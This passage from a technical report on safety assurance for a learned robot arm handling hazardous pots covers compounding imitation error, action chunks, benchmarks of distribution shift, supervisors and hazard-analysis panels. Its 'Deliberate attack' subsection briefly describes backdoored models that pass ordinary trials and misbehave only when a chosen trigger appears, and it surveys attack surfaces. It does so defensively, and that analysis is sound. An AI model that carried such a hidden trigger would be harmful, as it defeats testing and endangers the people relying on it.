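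Their main theorem assumes that the physics and the demonstrator are smooth and free of randomness. Disturbances die away both when nobody intervenes and when the demonstrator is in control. The learner doesn't know the physics and has only the demonstrations, with no chance to experiment or ask for more. Finally, the learned policy must respond smoothly to the current state alone, and any noise it adds must have the same distribution in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues then construct a family of problems in which a learner can reach an error of order $\varepsilon_n$ on the demonstrations, where $n$ is their number. For every learning method that produces such policies, at least one problem in the family gives

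$$\text{error in use} \;\ge\; C\,\min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

$H$ is the number of steps, $C$ doesn't depend on $H$ or $n$, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply and how abruptly the policy's response can change. The error therefore grows exponentially with the length of the task until it reaches a ceiling. This worst-case result shows that such problems exist, but it doesn't show that picking up pots is one of them.

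The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations in the region that matters. Each has a sideways and a forward coordinate, and every demonstration there starts with a forward displacement only. Nobody ever sees how the demonstrator would correct a sideways one. Suppose the policy copies the demonstrator's response to forward displacements and answers a sideways displacement $x$ with a correction of $kx$. If the free parameter in the construction is 0.5, each step multiplies $x$ by

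$$1.5 + k \;\text{ in the first system,} \qquad k - 0.875 \;\text{ in the second}$$

A demonstrator who knows which system it is controlling can cancel the error at once, with $k = -1.5$ in the first and $k = 0.875$ in the second. The learner doesn't know which system it has, and its best compromise, $k = -0.3125$, multiplies the size of a sideways displacement by about 1.19 at each step in both systems. The displacement therefore grows about 31-fold in 20 steps, and a small learning error elsewhere in the task is enough to start this growth. Both systems would settle safely without any correction, but copying the demonstrator's forward corrections removes the link between the two coordinates that made the first system settle.

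In a simulation of a problem from this family, purely random commands produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies. Diffusion policies did better than plain behavioural cloning, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight helped further. Neither kind of policy fits the theorem's definition of a simple policy, because a diffusion policy's noise can depend on the state and a chunked policy acts on old observations. Simchowitz and colleagues show that when the system is unstable without the demonstrator, there are problems on which no learning method can avoid exponential growth in error from ordinary demonstrations alone.

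### How action chunks can limit the growth

An arm that carries out a whole chunk of actions doesn't react to its errors until the chunk ends. In a stable system this can help, because disturbances have time to fade before the policy responds again. As a simplified, invented example, suppose a poor response doubles the error, and the system on its own shrinks it by 10% per step. Over a chunk of ten actions, one doubling followed by nine steps of shrinking leaves about 77% of the original error. If the policy responded just as poorly at every step, the error would keep doubling.

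Zhang and colleagues proved a general version. If the system is stable on its own and the chunks are long enough, the error in use is at most a fixed multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The required length grows only with the logarithm of certain constants of the system, so fairly short chunks may do. The guarantee requires the arm to execute each chunk, so it does not cover a policy that predicts ten actions, carries out one and then predicts again.

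Zhang and colleagues argue that many robots meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling the hand towards its commanded position. This is plausible for a hand in free air but less convincing for a pot that has begun to tip, since the controller corrects the position of the hand, not the tilt of the pot.

### The dispute over why chunks help

Two studies from August 2026 question whether this explains the success of chunks in practice. Lazzati and colleagues compared chunks with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but use an image from several steps earlier. A delayed policy reacts continually, so it should do worse than a chunked policy if chunks help because the arm reacts less often. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, policies that acted on the latest image succeeded in 68.9% of rollouts, chunked policies in 89.2% and delayed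 policies in 94.0%.

Their theory covers systems in which errors may not fade by themselves. For a task of $H$ steps, the error of a policy that uses the latest state can grow as fast as $2^H$. With chunks or a delay of $k$ steps, it grows no faster than about $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For 100 steps and $k = 10$, the factors are roughly $10^{30}$ and $3 \times 10^{10}$. Both are far too large to predict a real robot's error, but chunks and delays give the same improvement. An older image helps because it comes from a time when the robot had strayed less from the demonstrations.

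Delay didn't fully explain the advantage of chunks. On Tool Hang, chunks succeeded in 75.2% of rollouts, compared with only 51.6% for single actions with a fixed delay. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised success to 71.8%, and on three tasks with a real arm it matched or beat chunks. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy also works like a group of slightly different predictors, one for each delay. At 50 to 60 actions per second, however, single delayed actions couldn't match chunks. These policies had also learned to predict actions from old images, so the results don't show that a delay is harmless when the policy hasn't learned to allow for it, as when a slow computer adds one.

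Zeng and colleagues argue instead that chunks help mainly by making up for missing memory. If a demonstrator pauses for ten steps, a policy that carries out the whole pause as one chunk doesn't need to keep track of how long it has waited. To test this, they trained policies on a simulated task of screwing a leg into a table top, with demonstrations from either people or a program that used only the current and previous states. Policies trained on human demonstrations succeeded most often when the robot carried out several actions before looking again, while those trained on the program's demonstrations did best when the robot looked after every action. When they added human-like pauses and repeated alignments to the program, several actions at a time worked best again.

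Compounding error still had some effect when data were scarce. With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless program, carrying out four actions at a time worked best, but this advantage largely disappeared with 200 or more. Collecting corrections from states where the policy had failed only slightly changed the best number of actions to carry out at a time.

Giving the policy more memory also reduced the need for long chunks. In the pill task, policies that used the last two images succeeded in 50% of trials when they carried out two actions at a time and 75% when they carried out eight. With the last eight images, the figures were 90% and 60%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the gap between 90% and 75% could be chance, but in a second real task the better chunk length also switched from long to short as memory grew. However, success with two actions at a time fell on both tasks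 when the policy used twelve images.

The two sides still disagree about why chunks helped on Tool Hang. Zhang and colleagues found this benefit even though the demonstrator needed no memory and the policy had the full state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that chunks helped because the policy had little training data, or because the demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time and keeping only its successes changed the pattern to be learned. Both sides could be right for different amounts of data, and Zeng and colleagues tested the remedies for compounding error on only one task. A team with 50 demonstrations should therefore still expect chunks to limit compounding error. With several hundred, it should try a longer memory and shorter chunks, because shorter chunks let the arm check its surroundings more often and stop sooner when a pot begins to slip.

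### Why fixed random numbers don't make a policy predictable

If a team fixes the random numbers that start each chunk, and the images, timing and rounding also match, the policy produces the same movements every time. After an accident, engineers can feed the recorded images and random numbers back into the policy to see which chunk went wrong. Repeated runs on the real robot never have exactly the same inputs, because the light, camera noise and pot's position change slightly.

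In the ideal case, fixing the numbers makes the arm deterministic, but it can still surprise its team in an untried layout, like the arm that dropped a pot only at 32 mm from the tray's edge. Suppose, with invented figures, that the arm succeeds in 90% of random draws at every layout. If the fixed numbers are typical, it will now succeed every time at about nine layouts in ten and fail every time at the rest. The outcome at each layout no longer depends on chance, but the team doesn't know which layouts will fail, so the best forecast for an untried layout is still 90% and the expected Brier score is still $0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$.

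Fixed numbers can make testing misleading. Fifty successes in a row at one layout would look like strong evidence, but in the ideal case the team would learn no more from them than from the first alone. If the arm will run with fixed numbers in service, the team should run the trials on fifty different layouts, and if it will draw new numbers each time, the trials should too.

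## Conditions that differ from the training data

Even if a robot arm's hardware and model stay the same, its results will vary if the conditions around it change. Machine-learning researchers call a difference between the conditions in training and in use a distribution shift. In the sealed box, a new lamp, a nudged camera or a pot from another supplier would each cause one, though a technician might not see why any of them would make the arm drop something.

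### Training data as an incomplete specification

The requirement for the sealed box might be "place every pot in the port without spilling", but the policy is trained only on recordings of people placing pots, say 200 of them. Adelard expects mismatches between the requirement and the recordings, and regards finding them as a significant challenge. If all 200 recordings show steel pots under the same lamp, many different policies fit them equally well. One policy might locate a pot by its outline and another by the bright reflection on its lid, and they would behave alike until somebody changed the lamp.

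Sometimes only the mix of familiar conditions changes, as when a new technician loads more pots near the left wall. The team can then recompute the failure rate by reweighting its test results for each part of the tray. But if plastic pots arrive for the first time, the team has no results for them and needs new trials. Conditions can also change gradually, as when a sensor degrades. According to Adelard, a robot trained mostly on data from the usual conditions may perform better at first, while one trained on more varied data may cope better with gradual change but be somewhat less accurate.

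### Why two nearby successes don't cover the gap between them

Engineers often test a system under a few conditions and assume it also works between them. A shelf that holds 10 kg in one test and 30 kg in another will also hold 20 kg, because bending increases steadily with load. The same reasoning works for a robot only if its results change slowly enough from one layout to the next.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each starting position of the pot always gives the same result. Let $m$ be the margin of a placement, meaning how many millimetres of clearance remain when the pot enters the port, with a negative margin for a miss. Suppose also that moving the pot's starting position by 1 mm changes the margin by at most $K$ mm. Two successful tests at positions $d$ mm apart, with margins $m_1$ and $m_2$, then guarantee success everywhere between them if

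$$m_1 + m_2 > K d$$

The margin can shrink by at most $K$ millimetres for each millimetre moved from either position, so it can reach zero between them only if $K$ times the distance between them is at least the sum of their margins. With hypothetical margins of 1.5 mm at two positions 2 mm apart, the margin is guaranteed to stay above zero for $K = 1$ but not for $K = 5$. Nobody knows $K$ for a large policy, and it has no finite value at a position where the policy switches from one grasp to another or where a finger just misses the pot instead of touching it.

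Denser testing soon becomes impractical. Ten settings for each of six factors make a million combinations. Testing each combination once, at one minute per rollout, would take almost two years.

A model's success rate can also fall steeply as a disturbance gets stronger. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 40 tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tests, and applied 22 disturbances at three strengths each. Across 93,800 simulated attempts, the models succeeded in 79–97% of undisturbed attempts and 40–63% of disturbed ones. As motion blur increased, a model called $\pi_{0.5}$ kept 67%, then 36%, then 0.5% of its normal success rate. Another, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at all three strengths of blur, but only 0.5% under the most severe disturbance to its joint readings, which removed information it relied on. Good performance under mild blur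 is therefore weak evidence of good performance under stronger blur or other disturbances.

### LIBERO-Plus and the newer models

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered the LIBERO tasks in seven ways: object layout, external camera, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. The changes ranged from small, such as turning the camera by 2°, to large, such as moving it up to twice as far away. The benchmark contains 10,030 tasks.

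In the first experiments, which covered ten models, $\pi_0$ (an earlier relative of $\pi_{0.5}$) fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. With the same changes, OpenVLA-OFT, another widely tested model, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% and 37.2%, respectively.

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* with six newer models, none of which had extra training for the altered conditions. They also used LIBERO-Para, a separate test of reworded instructions. Each model completed three full runs, totalling 6,000 episodes on ordinary LIBERO, 30,090 on LIBERO-Plus and 12,276 on LIBERO-Para. The table gives success rates in per cent. An asterisk marks models whose set-up Wang and colleagues had not yet confirmed as fully matching the official one.

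| Model | Ordinary LIBERO | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Lighting changed | Objects rearranged | Instruction reworded (LIBERO-Para) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 96.8 | 86.5 | 71.3 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 94.9 | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| FastWAM | 96.6 | 44.7 | 72.0 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 51.2 |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0* | 97.9 | 57.0 | 68.4 | 93.7 | 79.2 | 82.2 |
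| Xiaomi-Robotics-0* | 98.1 | 40.2 | 55.6 | 94.5 | 75.9 | 75.7 |
| Cosmos Policy* | 97.6 | 72.7 | 52.6 | 98.5 | 84.0 | 70.5 |

The ordinary scores differ by less than two points, so they barely help in choosing between these models. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 has the best ordinary score but the worst score with a moved camera. Every figure in the table comes from simulation, and none of the tasks is industrial, despite the benchmark's name. The three runs repeated the same tests on the same trained model, so their close agreement doesn't show how much the scores would change if the model were retrained.

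Scores on LIBERO-Plus are rising. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall, compared with 98.2% under ordinary conditions. Its score with a different starting pose is 96.2%, but moved cameras and large rearrangements remain difficult. Training on varied conditions can raise scores. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional simulated demonstrations with altered conditions, and its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a different starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same software generated the variations for training and testing, so the gain would probably be smaller for other kinds of change.

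Several conditions may change at once. If $s_0$ is the ordinary success rate and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the rates under two separate changes, the rate under both would be

$$s_{AB} = \frac{s_A\, s_B}{s_0}$$

if each change cut success by the same proportion with or without the other. For OpenVLA-OFT, a moved camera (59.7%) and image noise (76.7%) would together give about 47%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes in 2,000 rollouts each and found that combinations consistently did worse than this kind of calculation predicts. A team that tests a moved camera and a dim lamp separately will therefore probably be too optimistic about a day when it has both.

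### Lighting and cameras

Changes in lighting had surprisingly little effect on the newer models. *RoboLab* (2026), another simulation, reports 90–100% success across changes in shadow, colour and brightness. Fei and colleagues attribute the newer models' robustness to the camera on the robot's wrist, which has a close view of the object whatever happens to the rest of the scene. When they blacked out the external camera, three models still succeeded in 43–67% of attempts. The success rates of older models with only an external camera often fell by more than 60 percentage points when the lighting changed.

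A moved camera is harder because it changes the relation between the image and the arm. If an external camera slides 20 mm to the left, a pot appears to move right in the image, and a policy that learned from one fixed camera may reach to the wrong place. In *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the largest camera shift, 10 cm, moves a target object by 31 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide, and the largest turn, 15°, moves it by 42 pixels.

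The wrist camera helps here too, but the policy can come to depend on it. OpenVLA-OFT lost 37 points when the external camera moved, while a version without a wrist camera lost 79. In *RoboLab*, however, success usually required the wrist camera to stay near its normal position. In the simulated tests of *MolmoSpaces* (2026), covering the external camera reduced $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate to 20%, and covering the wrist camera reduced it to 2%. In the sealed box, powder on the wrist camera's lens could impair the robot more than a failed lamp would.

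Real robots are also sensitive to camera position, and the task makes a big difference. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested policies from camera positions not used in training. A policy trained with several cameras hung headphones on a stand in 5 of 30 attempts, and an improved training method raised this to 14. With the improved method, the robot handled a laptop lid successfully in all 30 attempts. Hanging the headphones required fine alignment and good depth perception.

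### Objects and starting poses

Moving the target object usually reduces a model's performance more than adding clutter does. Fei and colleagues found that several models coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target was somewhere new. They conclude that these models had learned where the object usually is instead of how to recognise it. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models that scored above 90% on ordinary LIBERO, also in simulation, fell to 0% under its changes, and that they kept making grasping movements after the researchers had replaced the target with an irrelevant object. An arm controlled by such a model might close its gripper on a tool that somebody had left in a pot's socket.

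The effects of changed conditions may appear only at the end of a task. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) reports tests of a real robot with a different tablecloth and background, light dimmed from 980 to 560 lux, and objects placed at random. The robot still carried out the steps in the right order, and the most common failure was a near miss in the last step. A supervisor watching the arm in the box might therefore see it grasp and carry the pot normally before the pot catches on the rim of the port.

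The arm's starting pose matters because the demonstrations usually begin from the same pose. It is also one of the easiest conditions to get right, since the software can return the arm to a standard pose before each rollout. But if a supervisor stops the arm halfway across the box with a pot in its gripper and then lets the policy continue, the arm resumes from a pose that may not appear in any demonstration.

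### The wording of instructions

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model still performs the correct task when someone rewords the instruction. It uses 4,092 reworded instructions for LIBERO-Goal, a group of tasks that all begin with the same scene, so the model can identify the task only from the instruction. In simulation, the success rates of seven model configurations fell by between 22.8 and 51.9 percentage points. The smallest drop was from 98.8% to 76.0%, and the largest was from 98.2% to 46.3%.

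Changing the name of the object lowered success rates the most. Replacing "stove" with a synonym such as "range", for instance, lowered the models' success rates by an average of 20 to 51 percentage points. Average success also fell from about 83% when the action wording stayed the same to about 48% for questions and hints such as "the stove is still off". Training one model on four times as many tasks made almost no difference.

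Kim and colleagues attribute 80–96% of the failures to choosing the wrong plan from the start, because in those cases the arm's path was further from the average successful path than any successful path was. This measure doesn't distinguish an arm heading for the wrong object from one taking an unusual route to the right object. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) describes the second pattern, in which the policy still chooses the intended object under new wording but fails to complete the task.

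Rewording the instruction was one of the less harmful changes in Fei and colleagues' LIBERO-Plus tests, which seems to contradict the findings above. It did less harm because the scene alone reveals what to do in many LIBERO tasks, so a policy can succeed without using the words. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

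*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested two robot-control models on the same group of tasks with correct, reworded and wrong instructions. With the correct instruction, both models completed the original task in 98.0% of episodes. With a wrong instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed the original task in 96.4% of episodes, while $\pi_{0.5}$ did so in 32.0%. Rewording the correct instruction had no clear effect on either model, so a test of rewording alone would have made them look equally good.

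For the sealed box, a short list of fixed commands, each with its own button, would remove most of the risk from rewording. The team should still test whether the arm obeys when the command changes. The stop button has to stop the arm without going through the policy, because telling the policy to stop might have no effect.

### People around the robot

None of these benchmarks involves a person near the robot. Wang and colleagues list human proximity and the severity of collisions among the factors their scores don't measure, and they warn against using the scores to justify unsupervised physical use. People can cause distribution shift even from outside a sealed box. A visitor at the window may cast a shadow over the tray or appear as a moving shape in the camera image. Technicians may also load the tray less carefully once the arm seems reliable.

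People also act as supervisors, and their main difficulty is telling a failure from a harmless surprise, such as a pot that reaches the port safely by an unusual route. Adelard points out that the first movements of an unconventional but correct plan can look just like a failure, so a supervisor may step in.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arm moves at 200 mm per second and turns towards a window 150 mm away. The supervisor has 0.75 seconds to notice the turn, judge it and stop the arm. Slowing the arm to 50 mm per second would give 3 seconds. Suppose also that 200 of every 10,000 carries look odd and that 5 of these are heading for a collision. If the supervisor stops all 200, 195 of the stops will be unnecessary, and each stop may leave the arm to restart from an unfamiliar pose. But a supervisor who waits to be sure may be too late to prevent the 5 collisions.

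Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) describe a method for finding such problems at the design stage in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. They draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side, mark each point where information passes between them, and ask how the exchange could go wrong. They ask separately about three properties that people often confuse. Variability is how much the output changes when the input stays the same, stability is how much it changes after a small change in the input, and robustness is whether performance declines gracefully near or just outside the intended conditions.

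One worked example is a fictional AI system that recommends landing orders to an air traffic controller. It draws on a real incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the fictional case, unusual data or small changes in the input lead to a recommendation that the controller can't understand in time. If this happens often enough, the controller may ignore the system even when it is right (disuse) or follow it without understanding it (misuse).

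Both could happen at the sealed box. After 195 needless stops, a supervisor may no longer react to odd movements. The design of the job would be partly to blame for a resulting accident, so recording it simply as human error would be unfair. Before relying on a supervisor, the team should rehearse both harmless surprises and real failures with dummy pots, and measure how often people tell them apart before the arm reaches the window.

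### Deliberate attack

The ordinary failure rate depends on how often everyday conditions fall in $F$, the set on which the policy fails, but an attacker chooses the conditions. If $A$ is the set of inputs that the attacker can produce, an attack can succeed whenever

$$A \cap F \neq \varnothing$$

meaning that at least one of those inputs causes a failure. The attacker still has to find it, but its rarity in everyday use offers little protection. An arm that fails in one layout in a million (an invented figure) may be excellent in normal service and still fail every time for someone who knows that layout and can recreate it.

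*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack surface as the first point at which an attacker can directly make part of the system untrustworthy. Liu, Guo and colleagues identify twelve, including the model and its training data, the instructions, the physical scene, the sensors, the network and the final control of movement. Their survey covers 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences. The attacks are concentrated on perception and on the commands that produce actions. They caution that these counts reflect what researchers study and don't show how likely each attack is.

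*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks during training from attacks during use. Someone who tampers with the training data may produce a model that passes every ordinary trial and misbehaves only when a chosen signal appears, so test results are not enough without records of where the data and model files came from. A defence against attacks during use has to work before the robot arm completes its movement, which rules out slow checks. The safety case should treat attacks separately from the ordinary failure rate and show who can reach each attack surface and what the arm could do if an attack succeeded.

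### Factors for the sealed box

The table applies these ideas to the invented example. "Controllable" means the team can hold the factor within set limits. "Measurable" means the team can't fully do that but can check the factor and act on the result. "Neither" means the team can't reliably do either before the arm moves.

| Factor | Status | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Controllable | Fit fixed lamps and cover the windows during a rollout |
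| Position of the external camera | Controllable | Bolt it down and check it against a fixed mark |
| Alignment and cleanliness of the wrist camera | Measurable | Photograph a test pattern before each batch |
| Position of the pot | Controllable | Use tapered sockets in the tray |
| Type of pot | Controllable | Admit only pot types that the team has tested |
| Powder on the outside of the pot | Measurable | Inspect each pot and record the result |
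| How the powder has settled inside the pot | Neither | Allow for an uneven load in the trials |
| Exact friction where the fingers touch | Neither | Test across a range of surfaces and limit the height of a drop |
| Starting pose of the arm | Controllable | Return the arm to a standard pose, including after a stop |
| Wording of the instruction | Controllable | Use a fixed list of commands |
| How technicians load the tray | Measurable | Photograph every tray and watch for changes |
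| How quickly and correctly a supervisor reacts | Measurable | Run regular drills with dummy pots |
| Combinations of changes that nobody has thought of | Neither | Limit the harm the arm can do if it fails |
| An attacker's choice of inputs | Neither | Restrict access and limit the arm's movement independently of the policy |

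## Finding hazardous decisions with a panel of experts

The team can't tell from a list of changeable conditions which ones could hurt somebody, because the danger also depends on what the robot is doing. Powder on the wrist camera's lens hardly matters while the arm is parked, but it could be dangerous while the arm lowers a pot into the port. To find the dangerous combinations, people who know the task, the robot and the hazard can go through the robot's decisions together, one at a time.

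*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), describes decision analysis, a procedure for finding hazardous decisions. It produces a list of hazardous scenarios, each combining what the robot is doing, a condition in its surroundings and a decision that could lead to harm. In one example, a robot is following a planned path, an object is in the way, and the robot keeps its speed and direction.

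### Choosing the panel and describing the task

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ran workshops on nuclear AI with the Environment Agency in 2023. According to their report, *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, a group of about 15 worked best. A panel for a single robot arm can probably be smaller, but it needs at least four kinds of knowledge.

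Operators know how the work is done in practice. They might mention that pots sometimes stick to the tray, or that technicians leave a cloth near the port at the end of a shift. Robot engineers know how hard the arm can push, how far it travels after a stop command and whether the gripper opens when the power fails. Machine-learning engineers know what the demonstrations contain. If no demonstration includes a blocked port, they can warn the panel that nobody knows how the policy would respond to one. Safety specialists know how far the powder could spread and how badly it could harm people outside. They also keep the ratings consistent.

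A panel that leaves out either developers or operations staff is likely to miss some uncertainties. In *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models* (2025), Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues interviewed eight practitioners from four robot projects. Developers knew little about the uncertainties in operation, and operations staff were unfamiliar with those in design.

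Before the meeting, someone has to describe the task step by step, with a clear start and end. Hawkins and colleagues separate steps where the robot needs information, written as yes-or-no questions such as "is the port clear?", from steps where it chooses what to do, which are the decision points. A learned policy has no list of decision points because it produces one action chunk after another, so the panel has to take them from the task. The sealed-box task might have six: which pot to approach, when to close the gripper, whether to lift, which route to take, when to lower the pot and when to let go.

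The description also needs the right level of detail. Hawkins and colleagues point out that "door" is too vague for an office robot, since some sensors can't detect a door made of translucent material. For the arm in the box, "pot" may have to be split into "clean pot" and "dusty pot".

### Working through one decision

At one point in the task, the arm holds a pot above the port. The port may be clear, or the previous pot's container may still be blocking it. The arm could lower the pot, hold still, carry the pot back to the tray or open its gripper. For each option, the panel asks what would happen if the port were clear and if it were blocked, both when the robot's assessment of the port is right and when it is wrong. The table shows some of the results for this invented case.

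| Port | Robot's belief | Decision | Outcome | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | Lower the pot | The pot enters the port | None |
| Clear | Blocked | Carry the pot back | An extra journey, on which the arm could drop the pot | Spill inside the box |
| Blocked | Blocked | Hold still | Work stops until someone clears the port | Delay |
| Blocked | Blocked | Lower the pot | The pot hits the container and may damage the seal | Breach |
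| Blocked | Clear | Lower the pot | The pot hits the container and may damage the seal | Breach |
| Blocked | Clear | Hold still | No collision, but only by luck | Delay |
| Either | Either | Open the gripper | The pot falls onto the port | Spill or breach |

The belief column prompts the panel to think about causes, even though nobody can read a belief out of a policy that turns images directly into movements. Hawkins and colleagues leave the belief out of the finished scenario because it is only one possible explanation of the decision. The two rows in which the arm lowers a pot into a blocked port therefore become a single hazardous scenario.

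Their worked table marks some combinations as impossible, such as a robot steering round an object that it hasn't detected. A panel should be more hesitant to rule out such combinations for a learned policy, which may swerve or pause for no visible reason.

Next, the panel adds conditions that could change the outcome or make it worse. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a robot that would bruise an adult but break a small child's bones, and that would hit harder on a wet floor because its wheels slip. At the port, a collision would be worse if a technician hadn't yet sealed the container on the other side.

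The number of rows grows quickly. Two true states, two beliefs and four options give 16 rows, and six decision points of this size give 96. Five conditions that can each be present or absent have 32 combinations, which raises the total to 3,072 rows. At two minutes a row, the experts would need about 100 hours of discussion. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) describes the same problem in road vehicles, where combining every situation with every malfunction can produce too many scenarios for experts to analyse.

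Rating the severity of the 96 basic rows first lets the panel study the conditions in detail only where a spill or a breach is possible. For each harmless row, the panel should still ask whether any condition would make it harmful. For example, holding still above a blocked port becomes harmful if the gripper loses its grip.

### The same decision under other methods

Safety engineers have older methods for finding hazards. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the parts of a system, the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, a panel applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse" to each intended step. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives.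 They then ask when a command would be unsafe because it is missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed or of the wrong duration.

The table shows each method applied to the same moment above the port. The findings are examples, and a good panel might find any of these hazards with any of the methods.

| Method | Question | What it finds at the port | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
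| FMEA | What if a part fails? | A worn finger pad lets the pot slip, or a broken sensor reports a clear port | A bad descent while every part works normally |
| HAZOP | What if the movement is too fast, too short, late or reversed? | The arm stops halfway and leaves the pot wedged in the port | The mistaken belief behind a movement that looks normal |
| STPA | When would a command be unsafe, and what could lead to it? | A supervisor presses "resume" because the screen shows an old image of a clear port | A false assumption that the whole panel shares |
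| Decision analysis | What might the robot choose in each true state? | The arm lowers a pot into a blocked port | A slightly tilted pot, because the table lists the port only as clear or blocked |

FMEA works poorly for a learned policy because "wrong output" is nearly the only failure mode anyone can list for it. Participants in the 2023 workshops raised this problem and suggested that AI might need a richer set of failure modes. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) criticises FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes) more broadly. It argues that they rely on a limited view of how accidents happen, which suited simple systems but can miss hazards from interactions between components.

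STPA covers interactions better, but it depends on the analysts' assumptions about the surroundings. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) describes it as systematic but relatively informal, with no automatic check for contradictions or false assumptions. The paper proposes using a formal model to check that the assumptions and safety constraints agree, and then searching a simulation for conditions in which an assumption fails. For example, if the analysts assumed that the port is always empty when the arm arrives, they would search for sequences of events that leave a container in it.

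The methods work well together. Hawkins and colleagues expect a team to analyse the conventional hazards separately, so the team would do an FMEA of the gripper, sensors and port alongside the decision analysis. Adding the HAZOP guide words to each option ("lower the pot too far", "lower it too late") would catch many errors of degree. STPA is probably most useful where a supervisor shares control with the policy.

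### The RAICo robotic glovebox

*Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes applying the first edition of the York guidance to a robotic glovebox at RAICo, a British collaboration on robotics and AI for nuclear sites. A glovebox is a sealed container with built-in gloves through which people handle hazardous material.

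The team used real hardware, a modified glovebox with two robot arms, intended for tests of remote sample processing. They paired it with hypothetical AI software that would use cameras on the box and on the arm to find a radioactive sample and take it through cutting, cleaning and packaging. They based this on vision software that RAICo already used for research on picking and placing objects. The safety engineers could therefore work with a real parts list and project team without adding risk to a live project.

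Listing every situation that might arise in the glovebox took too long, so the team limited the study to four tasks: travelling to a destination, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample and classifying objects. Travelling and grasping occur in many other jobs, cutting was obviously dangerous, and a misclassified object could affect the other tasks. The team excluded moving items out of the glovebox, which they knew to be hazardous but didn't consider feasible with the technology of the time. This excluded task is the closest equivalent to lowering pots into the packaging port, the most dangerous step in the sealed box, so the study offers little direct help with that step.

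The decision analysis produced many outcomes, and the team used severity ratings to pick out those that could harm people. The possible harms were cuts and other wounds, indirect exposure to radiation during normal work, and direct exposure after a complete system failure. Few conditions were relevant because light, pressure and humidity inside the glovebox were controlled.

Mulvana and colleagues describe two of the resulting scenarios. In one, the arm is travelling with an object and continues along its path even though its own mounting frame is in the way. The collision could damage the frame and breach the glovebox, so the team required the arm to keep a safe distance from the frame while travelling. In the other, the arm continues to grasp a radioactive object even though it has the wrong gripper attached. This could damage the object or contaminate the gripper, and so spread contamination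 inside the glovebox. The team therefore required the arm to make sure it has the correct gripper when it grasps an object.

Both requirements still need engineering work. For instance, "safe distance" has to be specified in millimetres and allow for how far the arm travels while stopping. But neither requirement seems to need AI. The frame is part of the fixed installation, so the arm's ordinary controller could enforce a no-go zone around it, and an electronic tag could identify the gripper.

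The team reached a similar conclusion about the whole project, finding that fixed automatic routines could easily have replaced the AI's decisions in a significant number of cases. Mulvana and colleagues warn that adding AI can make a robust system less safe. In the sealed box, the tray and the port never move, so the robot could carry the pot between them along a programmed route, leaving the policy to handle only the grasp. Removing a decision in this way also removes its rows from the analysis.

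Mulvana and colleagues expect an AI safety case to take at least as much effort as the conventional one, roughly doubling the time spent on safety assurance in the short term. They base this estimate on one project that was about 40% complete, and expect later projects to go faster as people gain experience. They also report that much of the work comes in the early stages.

The weakest part of the study is its evidence that the list was complete. The guidance didn't explain how to show that a team had considered every relevant condition, so the team relied on peer review instead of a systematic check. Reviewers from the same field may well overlook the same things as the panel. Because the AI didn't exist, nobody could compare the list with the failures of a real policy.

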